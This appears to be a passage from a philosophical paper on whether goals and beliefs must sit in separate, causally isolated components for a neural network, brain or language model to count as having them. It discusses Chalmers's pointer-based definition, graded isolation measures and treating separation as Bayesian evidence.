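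Inactivating an area is a more direct test. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) studied monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in LIP, an area of the parietal cortex, track this decision closely, but inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on the monkeys' accuracy. Inactivating MT, an area that processes visual motion, severely impaired their judgments. In 2019 Zhou and Freedman found that inactivating LIP did impair monkeys' decisions, especially when the dots fell in the part of the visual field that the area serves. An area can thus matter for only part of a decision. As with ablation in language models, inactivation may also have no effect because other areas compensate.

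A disjointness test should therefore count only the places where a component is used. If it counted every place from which the component can be decoded, hardly any transformer could pass, since almost every layer of an ideal transformer retains its whole input. Nobody knows whether the mouse passes a test that counts only places of use. The third claim in the argument against the requirement is well supported for regions and single neurons, but it is still an open question for the subspaces that the animal uses.

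### Storage that moves

Chalmers worried that his own account of computation would produce false negatives. It requires each component of a computation to have its own physical region. A computer with virtual memory doesn't meet this requirement, because it stores an item wherever there is free space and finds it again using a pointer, a record of the item's current address. The same memory cell may hold many different items over a day, so no component has a fixed region, yet the computer clearly runs its program.

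The fruit-seeking agent can work with three units. Two hold the goal and the belief, and the third is a pointer to the one that currently holds the belief. When the agent looks again, it writes the apple's location into the unit that the pointer indicates. The first unit holds the goal at some times and the apple's location at others, so overwriting it will sometimes change the goal and sometimes the belief.

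Chalmers suggests two ways to keep such cases. One is a more flexible condition of independence, which he leaves open. The other is a two-stage definition. The machine must first implement a more complicated computation under the usual rule, with a separate region for each part. For the agent, the parts are the two storage units and the pointer. That computation must then stand in a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler one, which has a goal and a belief. Here the relation is that the pointer indicates the belief and the other unit holds the goal.

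The result depends on which relations count as suitable, and Chalmers doesn't say. If any relation counts, the problem he wanted to avoid comes back. A lookup table passes the first stage as a machine with one part, its serial number, and the second stage can then translate serial numbers into goals and beliefs. Geiger and colleagues warn more generally that looser limits on the mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents. The following table applies the idea to the agents and devices described so far.

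| What the second stage may do | Agents it keeps | False goals it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Follow pointers, which must indicate different units | Those that move a goal or belief from unit to unit | Only those that already have units of their own |
| Follow pointers and rotate the axes | Also those with rotated units | Also parasite goals, and the device that always moves left but has a dormant "right" switch |
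| Anything | All of them, including the single number k | Also the lookup table, and almost any network with the right behaviour |

Following pointers is a modest change that keeps a real class of agents, and the rule that two pointers may never indicate the same unit stops an observer from reading one unit as both the goal and the belief. The requirement would still reject a mouse whose neurons respond to combinations of variables. The change may be necessary for language models, because attention can fetch an instruction from wherever it appears in the prompt. A test that looked for the goal at a fixed position in the text would miss it whenever rewording the prompt moved the instruction.

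### Degrees of isolation

Another option is to measure how causally isolated the goals, beliefs and planner are, instead of requiring separate subspaces. Everyday psychology doesn't expect perfect isolation. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so it is doubtful that anyone loses beliefs strictly one at a time. A graded measure can allow for this by counting only the changes that the causal model doesn't predict, which also allows beliefs to depend on the goal.

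Many distributed agents meet this condition, including those with rotated units, the oblique coding, or a goal and belief spread over a thousand units. A brain could meet it in principle, but nobody can yet edit one precisely enough to check.

A test of isolation alone is too easy to pass, because changing an idle unit disturbs nothing. The test also has to measure whether the change has its intended effect, as RAVEL's *Cause* score does. Even then, the parasite goal in the four-unit device passes unless researchers also check, for example by ablation, whether the device depends on it. If the editor may re-code the layer without limit, the trivial map scores perfectly on both isolation and intended effect.

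Someone must also choose a threshold for the goal-swap score. With linear maps, the lookup table scores 14 out of 16 and the agent that stores the single number scores 12, so any threshold that keeps the agent also admits the table.

### Separation as evidence

Researchers could also treat separation as evidence that a network has goals and beliefs, rather than as a condition for having them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often networks with goals pass the separation test compared with networks without goals.

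Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of networks with a goal pass a unit-level test and 10% of those without one do. A researcher who began at even odds should be about 86% confident of a goal after a pass and about 31% confident after a failure, so a failure is evidence against a goal but doesn't rule it out. Now suppose the researcher may use any re-coding, so that 99% of networks with a goal pass and 98% of those without one do too. A pass then raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to only 50.3%. This approach allows any re-coding, but a pass is very weak evidence of a goal when the re-coding lets almost every network pass.

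The same reasoning applies to brains. If animals with goals pass the unit-level test no more often than systems without goals, perhaps because mixing is useful to the animals, the result is no evidence either way. We can still attribute goals to the mouse based on other evidence, such as how it behaves when someone moves the water. Failing the test is not enough to rule out any kind of distributed agent.

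The real figures are hard to find. Researchers could estimate them by running the test on networks whose workings they know, some built around a goal and others around a lookup table. The models in *InterpBench* are a start, but Gupta and colleagues trained them to keep each step in its own component, so results on them would overstate the test's accuracy. Researchers would also need agents that are known to have a goal and to store it in a distributed way. To build those, they would first have to decide what makes something a goal, other than separate storage.

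Even when other evidence makes it nearly certain that a network has a goal, an engineer may have no way to edit that goal without altering the network's beliefs. Causal isolation therefore remains a condition for changing the goal alone, and the engineer has to establish it for the particular edit and network.
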